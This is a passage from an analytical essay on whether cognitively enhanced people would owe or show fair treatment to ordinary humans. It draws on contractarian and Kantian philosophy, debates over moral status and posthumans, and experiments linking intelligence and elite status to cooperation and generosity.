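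In a simple model of this argument, disaster happens only if the correlation between two people's values breaks down among extreme options. Suppose their ratings of possible futures follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.9. If the first person picks a favourite from 1,000 random futures, it will be about 3.2 standard deviations better than average by that person's standards and about 2.9 by the other's. With a million futures, the figures rise to about 4.9 and 4.4, so the second person also does better when the first has more options. But if the correlation falls to zero among extreme options, the second person can expect only an average future, meaning an average arrangement of all the matter in the universe, which would be of no use to anyone.

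The factual question is whether human values stay correlated in situations far from any that people have experienced. Carlsmith says nobody has yet properly defended the convenient hypothesis that people would come to agree if they thought about their values for long enough. Someone with a false belief about bridges will eventually see a bridge fall down, but no similar event corrects unusual values. Many people also care most about themselves and their families, and two perfectly selfish people can agree on every fact and still want different things.

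Carlsmith thinks a great many people would create a far better future than a paperclip-making AI would, and he is wary of judging anyone by what they would do as dictator of the universe. If trusting someone required their values to match one's own exactly, people could trust only themselves, and not for long, because reading a book or falling in love might change their values slightly. Carlsmith thinks this absurd result suggests that something in the original argument needs to change, whether it concerns humans or AI.

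A comment shown with *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* gives another reason to doubt that different values are so dangerous. Each new person has different values and slightly reduces our share of power, but other people also invent, produce and trade things that we want. Hardly anyone would be better off, even selfishly, if the world had 800 million people instead of 8 billion. This suggests that powerful beings with different values don't always make our situation worse.

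Comparing enhanced people to new babies works well if they would live as ordinary citizens, but it is less reassuring about a small group with a decisive advantage. A new baby gets about one eight-billionth of humanity's power and grows up under laws that others enforce. Population growth might be much more worrying if one baby could overrule everyone else.

### Facts and standards of comparison

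Some of these disputes are factual, and researchers could investigate them by looking for links between genes that affect intelligence and genes that affect cruelty, or by measuring how often leaders have psychopathic traits. A commenter on the reply to Millidge suggests studying twins during puberty, when new drives appear in a mind that is already fairly capable. If higher intelligence made values less predictable, the changes might be stranger in more intelligent teenagers. Such a study would provide weak evidence about people far outside the normal range, but more than anyone has now. How well developers can inspect and correct AI is also a factual question, which researchers can test on existing systems.

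Other disagreements depend on what people compare enhanced humans with. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them with a superintelligent AI built by present methods, which they expect to kill everyone. By that standard, even a fairly selfish group of humans looks safe. The third commenter in the superbabies discussion eventually accepted that conflicts between humans threaten the species less than a misaligned AI would, but added that these conflicts would matter much more if AI turned out to be aligned. People who expect AI to go well therefore have less reason to accept the risks of enhancement, even if they agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about what enhanced people would be like.

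Some people disagree about which outcomes are worst. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* describes a case in which enhanced people kill all other humans as very bad, but still places some importance on the future remaining human. By contrast, one commenter on *How to Make Superbabies* would prefer an AI that kills everyone to powerful humans who might keep others alive and torture them. More evidence about enhanced people's motives could change how likely each outcome seems, but it would not settle which is worse.

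Neither comparison with AI is enough to decide whether to let a small group hold power over everyone else. Such a group could be much safer than a misaligned AI and still be far too dangerous to trust without limits. It is more useful to compare the group without limits to the same people under institutions that can refuse or remove them. The choice between the two would matter even if everyone in the group were kind, because people with good intentions can be wrong about what others want.

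## Whether the more capable owe anything to the less capable

Enhanced people could have a duty to respect other people's interests even if they didn't care about them, just as a debtor who despises the lender still owes the money. This matters because feelings can fade, and a group that no longer felt anything for the rest of humanity might still listen to an argument that it had such a duty. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a good argument for one. Some think that people owe each other justice only while they are roughly equal in power, and others think that the obligation has nothing to do with power.

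### Justice between rough equals

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes started from the claim that people are nearly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest, "either by secret machination or by confederacy with others". He thought people were even more equal in mind than in body, partly because good judgement comes from experience, which everyone gains at the same rate. Since nobody is safe, everyone has a reason to agree to stop attacking one another, and to set up a ruler who punishes anyone who breaks the agreement.

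Later in the book, Hobbes also considers someone who is not vulnerable in this way. He argues that God's right to rule comes from irresistible power, and that any man with such power would have had no reason to make an agreement and could have ruled everyone as he saw fit. Hobbes adds that even people who are unequal by nature should treat each other as equals, because those who think themselves equal won't make peace on any other terms. This reasoning protects the less able only while their refusal to make peace would leave the others worse off.

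By Hobbes's standard, a few hundred enhanced people living among millions of others would still be roughly their equals, because they would have to sleep and eat, and a crowd could overpower them. His argument would no longer apply if they were completely protected from everyone else, but intelligence alone would not exempt them.

David Hume considered a more extreme inequality in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak in body and mind to ever make us feel the effects of their resentment. Hume thought the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice, and they could own only what we let them keep. Annette Baier observes in *Hume on Resentment* that these creatures can follow orders, give up possessions and resent their inferior position. They understand what is happening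 to them, but the conventions that create rights and duties were not made with them or for their benefit.

Hume argued that justice consists of conventions, such as property and promises, which exist because they are useful to the people who keep them. A convention with someone who can neither help nor hurt us would serve no purpose. Hume thought this was our relation to animals. He remarked that Europeans had been tempted to see Native Americans in the same way, and had then abandoned justice and even humanity in dealing with them. Enhanced people might likewise greatly overestimate their own superiority and act on the mistake.

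The philosopher David Gauthier developed a modern version of this view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His theory is a form of contractarianism, which holds that moral obligations rest on terms that self-interested people would agree to for mutual benefit. The theory is attractive because it gives even people who care about nobody else a reason to behave well. But Gauthier accepted that when people are very unequal, the stronger person may gain most by coercing the weaker one, and the theory then gives the stronger person no reason to hold back.

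### A bargain between unequals

Suppose that Ada is more capable than Ben. Alone, Ada can produce *a* and Ben can produce *b*, while together they can produce *T*. If they split the gain from working together equally, Ben receives

*b + (T − a − b)/2*

Under Gauthier's own rule, each side gives up the same fraction of the most it could have claimed. When the two can divide the product however they like, this also splits the gain equally. The table shows what happens as Ada becomes better at working alone.

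| Ada alone | Ben alone | Together | Gain from cooperating | Ada receives | Ben receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 10 | 100 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| 80 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 85 | 15 |
| 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 90 | 10 |

For each extra unit that Ada can produce alone, Ben gets half a unit less, although he works as well as before. In the last row, Ada no longer needs him, so he gets only what he could produce alone.

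The table keeps the joint product at 100, but a more capable Ada would probably also produce more with Ben. If she could make 1,000 alone and 1,050 with him, the gain from working together would be 40. Ben would receive 30, as in the second row, but his share of the total would fall from 30% to about 3%. The amount he can demand depends on how much Ada gains from working with him, not on how wealthy she is.

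Two people can both gain from trade even when one is much more capable. Suppose Ada earns 500 an hour as an engineer and can cook a meal in half an hour, while Ben takes an hour. Cooking costs Ada 250 in lost earnings, so she is better off paying Ben any amount below that, even though she cooks twice as fast. Economists call this comparative advantage. Trade would stop helping Ben if a machine could cook the meal for less than he needs to live on, or if Ada wanted the land his house stands on more than she wanted his cooking.

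Ben's position is much worse if Ada can threaten him. In the last row, if Ada could seize everything Ben produces at a loss to herself of 4, she would have 96 without an agreement and he would have nothing. An agreement would save the 4 she would lose by using force, so each of them would gain 2. Ben would end up with 2 after handing over 8 as tribute, which is less than he would have if Ada did not exist.

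Gauthier tries to exclude such bargains with a rule adapted from John Locke, which forbids a person to improve their own position by making others worse off than they would have been in that person's absence. Ben's starting point would then be 10 again. Gauthier defends the rule partly by arguing that people who have been robbed won't cooperate willingly, so an agreement that grew out of force would not last. This gives Ada a good reason to accept the rule while she needs Ben's willing cooperation, but in the last row she doesn't need it.

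Many people reject contractarianism because of whom it leaves out. Gauthier acknowledged that a morality of mutual benefit does not cover animals or people with severe congenital disabilities. Most of us think that someone's helplessness makes it worse to hurt them, so a theory that permits hurting them because they are helpless seems to fail to capture what is wrong with cruelty. A contractarian can reply that people who contribute care about their children and disabled relatives, and will insist on protecting them. But then a helpless person's safety depends on whether someone powerful cares about them. This might protect the unenhanced parents of enhanced people but not unenhanced strangers.

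Another reply is that the strong may later be surpassed. The first enhanced generation might expect an even more intelligent one to follow. It would then want everyone to believe that superiors must respect inferiors, and could try to establish this as a custom. But if the next generation had nothing to gain from the first, it would have no contractarian reason to keep the custom.

### Kindness and dependence

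Benson-Tilsen raises a psychological version of the same worry in *Downside risks of genomic selection*. Humans may be kind only while they depend on one another, and become cruel when they no longer do. If so, highly enhanced people could be dangerous simply because they no longer needed everyone else. Benson-Tilsen lists this among many possible risks, warns that some of them are unlikely, and expects people selected for intelligence to make moral progress.

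This conjecture is about what people would do, while Gauthier's theory is about what they would have reason to do. If only Gauthier's theory is true, self-sufficient people might be kind to others without owing them anything. If only the conjecture is true, they would be cruel, and wrong to be so. The worst case for the less capable is that both are true, because the stronger group would feel no sympathy and would be making no mistake.

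The conjecture that humane feeling depends on mutual need is particularly damaging to Hume's position. He expected humane feeling to protect the weak creatures once justice no longer applied to them. If the conjecture is right, they would lose both protections at the same time.

Ordinary life provides some evidence against the strong form of the conjecture. People nurse relatives with advanced dementia who can give nothing in return and may not recognise them, and some leave money to strangers in distant countries. But they do these things in societies where they depend on many other people, who may think less of anyone who abandons a parent. Nobody has observed a group of humans that needed no one outside it. Experiments on how powerful people treat others can test only a weaker claim, that less dependence makes people somewhat less considerate.

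Whether the more capable depend on the less capable also matters. A single person of enormous ability would still need farmers, doctors and friends, but several million enhanced people might find all of these among themselves. Benson-Tilsen notes that they might also increasingly marry each other, and that a reproductively isolated population could gradually come to share fewer of everyone else's values.

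### Debts, dignity and talent

Plato thought the most capable people owed something to others even when they would prefer to be left alone. In the *Republic*, he compares most people to prisoners in a cave who mistake shadows for reality. A few escape through years of education and would be happier staying outside to study. Socrates says they must go back down and take their turn at governing. When Glaucon objects that this forces a worse life on them, Socrates replies that the city educated them for its benefit as well as their own. He adds that philosophers who taught themselves without their city's help would owe it nothing for their upbringing.

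This obligation rests on what the philosophers have already received, so unlike Gauthier's bargain, it does not depend on what they still need. It would apply neatly to people enhanced through a public programme, but less so to someone whose parents had paid a private clinic. Defenders can answer that every clever person has received a language, mathematics and safe streets from others. Still, nobody asks children whether they want an education or an altered genome, and it is doubtful that a benefit someone never agreed to can create a debt of lifelong service. Plato's obligation is also a duty to rule, which people can perform while giving the ruled no say, so it does not by itself give the less capable any rights.

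Immanuel Kant based people's rights on their ability to set goals and act for reasons. In private notes from the 1760s, he wrote that he had once despised ordinary people for their ignorance, until reading Jean-Jacques Rousseau corrected him. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argued that every rational being exists as an end in itself, so nobody may treat another person merely as a means. A person has dignity and cannot be replaced by an equivalent, as things with a price can. An enhanced person who reasoned ten times as well would therefore not have ten times the dignity. Kant's principle also forbids a brilliant adviser from tricking people into a policy, even one that benefits them, because the trick bypasses their own judgement.

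Kant reasons that I can't help valuing my own rational nature, and that every other rational being values its own for the same reason. He concludes that I must value theirs as well. Critics deny that this conclusion follows. Two parents can each love their own child for the same kind of reason, and neither makes a logical error by caring less about the other's. If the critics are right, an enhanced person who cared only about the rational nature of enhanced people would not be irrational, though they might be contemptible.

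Kant's view also has a problem with people who cannot reason in the required way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* traces this problem mainly to theories that base moral status on individual attributes, because some humans lack whatever attribute the theory requires. Philosophers have responded by choosing an attribute that more people share, by extending full status to the rest as a courtesy, or by giving up individual attributes altogether. They would face the same choice about ordinary people if someone proposed a more demanding attribute that only enhanced people had.

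In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that nobody deserves their natural talents, any more than they deserve rich parents. He asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what talents they would have. He thought they would treat the distribution of talents as a common asset and let the talented earn more only if this also benefited the worst-off. Suppose one economy gives everybody 10, a second gives the talented 30 and the rest 15, and a third gives the talented 60 and the rest 12. Rawls's principle favours the second, because the worst-off do best there.

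Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that this treats able people as resources for everyone else. Rawls can answer that society shares the benefits of the distribution of talents and leaves people free to choose their own work. A more serious difficulty here is that Rawls followed Hume in assuming that questions of justice arise among people with roughly similar powers, none of whom can dominate the rest. His theory was built for that situation, which a very capable group might end. Someone could still argue that people who didn't know whether they would be enhanced would want strong protection for the unenhanced. But people who know they are enhanced need a reason to set that knowledge aside, and if the reason is fairness, the argument assumes that they already care about being fair to the unenhanced.

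### Justifying an action to someone who can't follow it

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) starts from the idea that we should be able to justify our conduct to each person it affects. On this view, an act is wrong if it would violate any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for living together. In his best-known example, a man is trapped under equipment in a television station, receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many millions are watching, because no single viewer would have nearly as strong a complaint as he would if we left him there.

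This gives the less capable considerable protection against being outweighed by greater numbers. A million enhanced people could not justify hurting one ordinary person by adding up the small benefits to each of them. The protection is weaker when a single enhanced person has a lot at stake. If enhanced people could live for a thousand years, each might claim to lose more by dying than an ordinary person would, and comparing individual complaints could then favour them.

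Scanlon's idea also seems to require that the less capable can understand the justification. Vincent Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* explores this difficulty in imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants. In one memoir, the humans may take only actions that ants can recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies die. In another, a "Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences" tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans do. It ends up sending ants on journeys at close to the speed of light. Conitzer is writing about superintelligent AI, but enhanced people who wanted to justify themselves to the rest of us could face the same choice between taking only actions we understand and acting on a theory of what we would accept, which we would have no way to check.

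Scanlon does not require an actual conversation, and he allows a trustee to object on behalf of someone who can't. But enhanced people would presumably be the only ones able to judge whether the trustee was doing this well. The ant example also exaggerates the gap between humans. A surgeon can usually explain an operation to a frightened patient well enough for the patient to accept or refuse it, and a person with an IQ of 175 shares a language and most of life's concerns with everyone else. For enhancements of a few standard deviations, the greater risk may be that enhanced people's explanations are too persuasive. Someone much better at arguing could make a selfish policy sound like one nobody could reasonably reject.

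### Whether enhanced people could count for more

All of these theories assume that the more and less capable count equally if they count at all, which some philosophers question. A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake. According to the same encyclopedia's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, full moral status usually includes a very stringent presumption against killing a being or experimenting on it. A mouse has some moral status, but most people think a human has more. If humans have more because of their greater mental ability, an enhanced person might have more than we do.

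In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Allen Buchanan doubts that enhancement could give people a higher moral status, because he thinks personhood is a threshold. On his view, a person is someone who can reason about what to do, hold others accountable and be accountable to them. Everyone who can do these things has the same moral status, however well they do them. Improving a person's reasoning would therefore produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being with a higher moral status". Buchanan admits he could be wrong, but wants anyone who believes in a higher status to describe what would qualify a being for it.

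Nicholas Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, replies that there may be another threshold above personhood. Agar compares personhood to a place in a language school. Students in the intermediate class vary a good deal in ability, but only a large enough improvement would move one of them to the advanced class. Similarly, all existing people could have equal moral status even if a "post-person" far outside the human range would have a higher one. Agar thinks we can't describe this higher status because it requires reasoning we can't do. If we fully understood that reasoning, we would already be post-persons.

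Agar therefore argues by induction from three known levels of moral status: rocks have none, sheep have some and persons have more. Practical reasoning can improve without limit, so it would be surprising if there were no level above persons. Agar adds that if beings with much better judgement sincerely told us they had higher status, we should defer to them, as weak mathematics students defer to good ones who tell them that 0.999… equals 1.

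Three levels are not much evidence for a fourth, and they differ in more than the amount of reasoning involved, since a sheep, unlike a rock, can suffer. Another weakness of the argument from deference is that post-persons would benefit from the conclusion they asked others to accept, whereas a mathematician gains nothing if 0.999… equals 1. Post-persons could be sincere and still biased, as were the many slaveholders who sincerely believed that they were superior.

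*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* gives a further objection to thresholds, which is that a tiny difference in ability can't plausibly make an enormous difference in how we may treat someone. Two beings just above and just below a threshold should therefore have nearly the same status, and most of the difference in status between a person and a mouse must come from how far apart their abilities are. This makes it hard to believe in a sharp line between the cleverest person and the dullest post-person. It also counts against Buchanan's view, because if status rises with ability, it would differ among existing people too. The paper concludes that we can't consistently hold both that all persons are equal and that persons are superior to animals.

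Even if Agar is right, most proposals for enhancement would not create post-persons. His lower threshold covers the whole range of ability found in humans so far, including people 5 standard deviations above the mean, and nobody thinks that those people have a higher moral status.

Agar thinks it would be wrong to create post-persons, even if they always behaved perfectly. We accept that it can be right to sacrifice a few people to save many others, for example by sending workers to their deaths to stop a nuclear reactor from destroying a town. We do not accept killing people in medical experiments merely to benefit others, but many of us accept killing monkeys for this purpose. Post-persons might be entitled to treat us as we treat monkeys, and since their ancestors were human, we would be well suited to research on their diseases. Our only complaint would be against whoever had decided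 to create them.

The argument depends on why it is wrong to experiment on people. It may be wrong because people can reason and hold others accountable, or because no other beings around have a higher status. Agar prefers the second explanation, because lower beings generally do seem available for higher ones to use. For example, we feed carrots to rabbits and test drugs on monkeys. But the first explanation is more natural. If superior beings arrived tomorrow, ordinary people would be no different, and being experimented on would be just as terrible for them.

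Thomas Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, agrees with Agar that post-persons are possible but rejects the conclusion that creating them would be wrong. Agar predicts that post-persons would make us worse off overall, since humans have made monkeys worse off. Douglas points out that humans often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar assumes post-persons would never mistreat us, so the right comparison is with a world where humans treated animals exactly as morality requires. If morality required humans to compensate animals generously for any harm, the animals might not be worse off.

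Douglas also argues that creating post-persons could be justified even if it harmed us. Imagine an observer who can add humans to a world that contains only animals. The animals will suffer as a result, but many of the humans will have rich lives, and it isn't obvious that the observer should refuse. Post-persons might have even better lives than ours, and any existing people we turned into post-persons would benefit too.

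This is a fair objection to the claim that creating post-persons would always be wrong, but it would do little to reassure those who remained ordinary. Douglas asks us to judge as an outside observer, but we would be making the decision from the position of the animals in the story. People are usually entitled to give some priority to their own survival, and hardly anyone thinks a village must accept its ruin so that happier people can move in.

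### Slavery or slaughter

In *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), the lawyers George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi worried more about what enhanced people would do than about what they would be entitled to do. They predicted that attempts to produce "better" children could eventually create a new species or subspecies, the posthumans, who would probably regard ordinary humans as inferior and "fit for slavery or slaughter". Ordinary humans might foresee this and kill the posthumans first. Because of this danger of genocide, Annas and colleagues called species-altering experiments potential weapons of mass destruction.

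A proposed treaty would ban human cloning and any pregnancy begun with an embryo, egg or sperm cell whose genes had been deliberately changed. It would also put the burden of proof on scientists, who would have to persuade the world to lift the ban before going ahead. As drafted, the treaty would not stop parents from choosing among unmodified embryos, the only one of these methods that companies now sell for raising intelligence.

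Annas and colleagues give two main reasons for their prediction. The first is the historical record. In a 2001 speech that the Center for Genetics and Society's *Remembering George Annas (1945-2025)* (2025) quotes, Annas said that "given the history of humankind" neither side was likely to see the other as equal in rights and dignity. The second is that human rights rest on membership of a single species. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *Humanism for personhood* rejects this claim and argues that rights belong to persons, whatever their species. That view addresses what posthumans and humans would owe each other, but not whether they would meet those obligations.

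Nick Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) replies that some group could always decide to enslave another, and that societies have laws and institutions to prevent this. These institutions don't require everyone to be equally able, since peaceful countries already include both people with severe disabilities and people of exceptional strength or talent. Like some of Millidge's critics, Bostrom also expects a continuum of ability instead of two separate groups. He notes that the tallest 90% of the population don't band together to kill or enslave the shortest 10%, although in principle they could.

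The example shows that the ability to dominate a group is not enough to make people do it. But height has rarely given people a common identity or a political cause, whereas religion, race and nationality have, and people have committed massacres in the name of all three. If the first cohort of enhanced people became as cohesive as Benson-Tilsen fears, they might resemble a nation more than they resemble tall people. In *Human Genetic Enhancements* (2003), Bostrom himself described how the children of the rich might pull so far ahead that humanity divides, for practical purposes, into two or more species. He suggested subsidising enhancement for poor families as a remedy. Jon Rueda, in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, likewise thinks that radical enhancement could speed up the emergence of a new species, though only in the very long term.

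The treatment of people with intellectual disabilities is a closer test of Bostrom's claim about institutions, and the record is mixed. During the twentieth century American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of them because officials had judged them "feeble-minded". The Supreme Court upheld the practice in 1927 by eight votes to one. The laws and courts that were supposed to protect the less capable harmed them instead. Later generations repealed most of these laws and gave disabled people much stronger legal protection. The victims had not become powerful, though some of them and their families campaigned for change. Many people without disabilities came to believe that they had always owed disabled people better treatment, which is hard to explain if justice extends only as far as mutual advantage.

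Annas and colleagues' historical argument is also less direct than it looks, because most of history's enslavers were no more intelligent by nature than the people they enslaved. They had better weapons, more wealth or the support of the state. This suggests that slavery does not require a difference in ability, but it leaves open whether such a difference would make slavery more likely. The prediction of a first strike by ordinary humans deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the first enhanced people would be children, and for about 20 years they would face far more danger from everyone else than they posed.

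Bostrom's reply covers a society in which many people gradually become more able under laws that still work. He treats separately the case of one person, or a small group, so radically enhanced that they could take over the planet. In that case he relies on the obligation of whoever intends to create such beings to make sure they have humane inclinations and no psychopathic tendencies, rather than on laws or the mixture of abilities in the population. The creator would have to do this in advance, because nobody could enforce the obligation afterwards.

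## How capable and powerful people treat others in experiments

Researchers have often given people a chance to help, cheat or exploit someone else, and compared the choices of people who differ in intelligence, elite membership or power. Here, intelligence means a score on a reasoning test, elite membership includes being on the usual path to an influential position, and power means control over what happens to the other people in the experiment. No experiment can show how enhanced people or unchecked rulers would behave.

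A Yale law student is on the path to an elite and is probably very intelligent, but has little power over anyone. An undergraduate whom a researcher picks at random to divide a group's pay has power for an hour, but may be neither very intelligent nor headed for an elite. We can therefore learn little about one from a finding about the other.

### Cooperation that pays

*Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) studied how intelligence affects cooperation among students at the University of Warwick. The students took a reasoning test based on visual patterns. Two days later the high scorers played a game in one session and the low scorers in another, without knowing how the researchers had grouped them. Across all versions of the experiment, 792 people took part.

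The main game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players chose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each earned 48 points, and if both defected, each earned 25. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other 12. After each round there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play again. Otherwise, everyone got a new partner.

High and low scorers cooperated about equally often at first. By the end, the high scorers were cooperating 80 to 90% of the time and the low scorers about 40%. The low scorers more often defected just after both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 points immediately but usually lost them far more later.

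Cooperation was profitable in this game even for someone who cared nothing about the other player. With a 75% chance of continuing, a pair plays four rounds on average. Two players who cooperate until the other defects can each expect 4 × 48, or 192 points. Someone who always defects against such a partner gets 50 points in the first round and 25 in each of the three rounds that follow on average, for a total of 125. If the partner turns out to be a constant defector, cooperating in the first round costs only 13 points. A selfish player should therefore start by cooperating if the chance of meeting a cooperative partner is more than

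*13 / (13 + 67) ≈ 16%*

An altruist accepts a loss so that someone else can gain. Nobody had to do that here, so the high scorers may simply have been better at seeing their own interests. Proto and colleagues tested this by lowering the chance of another round to 50%. Cooperation then gains only 21 points with a cooperative partner, and the same calculation gives a threshold of 38%. Both groups rarely cooperated under these conditions, except in one session of high scorers. High and low scorers were also about equally likely to say they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice.

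By contrast, students who scored high on agreeableness, a personality trait that includes trust and altruism, cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, before they could have learned that cooperating would earn them more. The difference mostly disappeared as everyone gained experience.

Other evidence supports the link between intelligence and cooperation. In 2008, the economist Garett Jones reviewed decades of prisoner's dilemma experiments at American universities and found more cooperation at universities whose students had higher average test scores. Less able people can also benefit from this cooperation. When Proto and colleagues mixed high and low scorers, the high scorers did not exploit their partners. The low scorers cooperated more than they had among themselves, and by the end the two groups were earning about the same.

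### When players know who scored higher

People in the mixed groups did not know who was more intelligent, but a group of exceptionally capable people would almost certainly know that they were more intelligent than others. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2023) tested how this knowledge affects players. The study recruited 430 people in Heidelberg and Frankfurt and showed some of them their own intelligence score and their partner's approximate score.

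In the prisoner's dilemma, which 100 of them played, this knowledge made people about 12 percentage points less likely to open by cooperating with a lower-scoring partner. The effect was stronger when the scores were further apart. The lower scorers changed their behaviour less and lost an average of 2.3 points in opening rounds, while the higher scorers' earnings did not change significantly. Lambrecht and colleagues think the higher scorers did not trust less intelligent partners to understand the benefits of cooperating.

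Other participants played a two-player game in which neither earned anything unless they agreed on one of two outcomes. One gave 48 points to the first player and 25 to the second, and the other did the reverse. The fair solution was to take turns. Players who knew they had scored higher insisted on their favourite outcome about 6 percentage points more often. More pairs failed to agree, so these players didn't get their favourite outcome more often, but their partners got theirs less often.

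In another version, the smaller payment was only 12 points. The higher scorers had more to gain from getting their way, but they did not insist more often when they knew the scores, and their partners got their own favourite outcome more often. Lambrecht and colleagues suggest that lower scorers were less willing to accept so little, and that this discouraged the higher scorers from insisting.

If that explanation is right, the higher scorers held back because they expected resistance, as theories of mutual advantage predict. That would be worrying for anyone who could not resist. But the effects were small, and the players were students who differed by a few points on one test. Their low trust may also have come more from the game than from contempt for less intelligent people.

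### Reasoning skill and moral conduct

Intelligent people could treat others badly without meaning to if they used their ability to defend what they already believed. Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters, Erica Dawson and Paul Slovic tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017) with about 1,100 American adults. They measured numeracy, the ability to use and understand numbers, then asked everyone to interpret the results of an invented experiment.

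In one version, 223 patients who used a new skin cream got better and 75 got worse. Among patients who didn't use it, 107 got better and 21 got worse. So 75% of the patients who used the cream improved, compared with 84% of the others, which means it probably did harm. Someone who looks only at the largest number would think the cream works. More numerate people were more likely to get the right answer.

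Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. These participants were more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics, by about 25 percentage points among the least numerate partisans and about 45 points among the most numerate. Kahan and his co-authors concluded that numerate people used their skill selectively, accepting the obvious answer if they liked it and working out the percentages if they didn't.

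*A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) tested the claim that numeracy makes this bias worse, using a large sample and an analysis planned in advance, and did not reproduce the original result. The original experiment is therefore poor evidence that cleverer people are more biased. The failed replication doesn't show that they are less biased, and a very capable group could still mislead itself about what other people need.

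Skill at moral reasoning seems to do little to improve behaviour. For *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed nearly 600 American professors. About a third taught ethics, a third taught other areas of philosophy, and the rest worked in other departments. They were asked about behaviour such as voting, giving to charity, donating blood, keeping in touch with their mothers and answering students' emails. Schwitzgebel and Rust checked some answers against records or tested the professors directly, for example by sending emails that appeared to come from students.

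Ethicists held stricter views on some questions but did not clearly behave better on any of them. About 60% of the ethicists thought regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, not much below the 45% among professors outside philosophy.

Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries in 2019. They also found that ethicists behaved no better on most questions, although this time the ethicists reported eating less meat.

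Everyone in the comparison was highly educated, so it tests training in ethics rather than intelligence. It also covers ordinary duties, such as calling one's mother, and someone who neglects those may still refuse to take part in a coup. But it counts against the hope that enhanced people would treat others well because they would be better at moral philosophy. Some of the ethicists had apparently concluded that eating meat was wrong and still ate it.

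### Yale law students and the price of giving

In 2015 Raymond Fisman, Pamela Jakiela, Shachar Kariv and Daniel Markovits published *The Distributional Preferences of an Elite*, which compared students at Yale Law School with other Americans. According to The Practice's *Economic Inequality* (2015), they tested 208 law students and a broadly representative sample of 309 Americans aged 40 or under. They also tested undergraduates at Berkeley and a group of wealthy, highly educated adults. Each participant repeatedly divided money with an anonymous stranger who had no say in the split.

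Someone who keeps everything in such a game may be selfish. But if giving the stranger $1 costs them $2, they may instead think the gift would be wasteful. To tell the two motives apart, the researchers varied the price of giving. The table shows how three simple types of people would divide $10, with the amount they keep first and the amount the stranger receives second.

| Cost of giving $1 | Cares only about own money | Wants equal amounts | Wants the largest total |
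|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $10 / $0 | $6.67 / $6.67 | $0 / $20 |
| $1 | $10 / $0 | $5 / $5 | Any division |
| $2 | $10 / $0 | $3.33 / $3.33 | $10 / $0 |

When giving the stranger $1 costs more than $1, a selfish person and someone who wants the largest total both keep all $10. When it costs less than $1, the selfish person still keeps everything, but the person who wants the largest total gives it all away. Someone who wants equal amounts spends more of the $10 on the stranger as the price of giving rises.

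Most people are somewhere between these types. Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv (2016), in *Distributional Preferences and Political Behavior*, who used the same method with 1,002 American adults, describe each person's preferences with the function

*u = [α·s^ρ + (1 − α)·o^ρ]^(1/ρ)*

where *s* is what the person keeps and *o* is what the stranger gets. The number *α* is the weight that people give to their own money: ½ for someone impartial and 1 for someone completely selfish. The number *ρ* describes the choice between equality and efficiency, which here means the total amount of money. People with a positive *ρ* spend less on the stranger as giving becomes more expensive, and people with a negative *ρ* spend more.

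Almost 80% of the Yale students cared more about efficiency than equality, compared with just under half of the general sample. The students were also less likely to be impartial and more likely to be selfish. Democrats outnumbered Republicans among them by more than ten to one, so most were not voting to cut their own taxes.

Yale Daily News' *Are the elite fundamentally different from other Americans* quoted Markovits as calling the result "an eliteness effect". That description doesn't fit selfishness very well, because the Berkeley undergraduates and wealthy adults were more often selfish than the Yale students, whom the researchers considered more elite. It fits the preference for efficiency better. Boston University reported that efficiency outweighed equality by four to one at Yale and by about three to two at Berkeley, while American adults split evenly.

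A bigger problem with the finding about selfishness is that *The Distributional Preferences of an Elite* compared people who had played different versions of the game. According to *Are elites really less fair-minded?*, a critical replication, the elite groups played interactive versions while the others only gave money away. A person who expects to receive money from another player might reasonably keep more. When everyone played the standard version, the replication found no significant difference between classes, and any difference was in the opposite direction.

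### Efficiency without self-interest

The best way to avoid confusing selfishness with efficiency is to have people divide money they can't keep. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (Preuss, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 271 business students at Cornell. Online workers had competed in pairs at a simple task, and the winner of each pair had received $6 and the loser nothing. Sometimes the winner was the better worker, and sometimes a coin toss had picked the winner. The students could move money from the winner to the loser.

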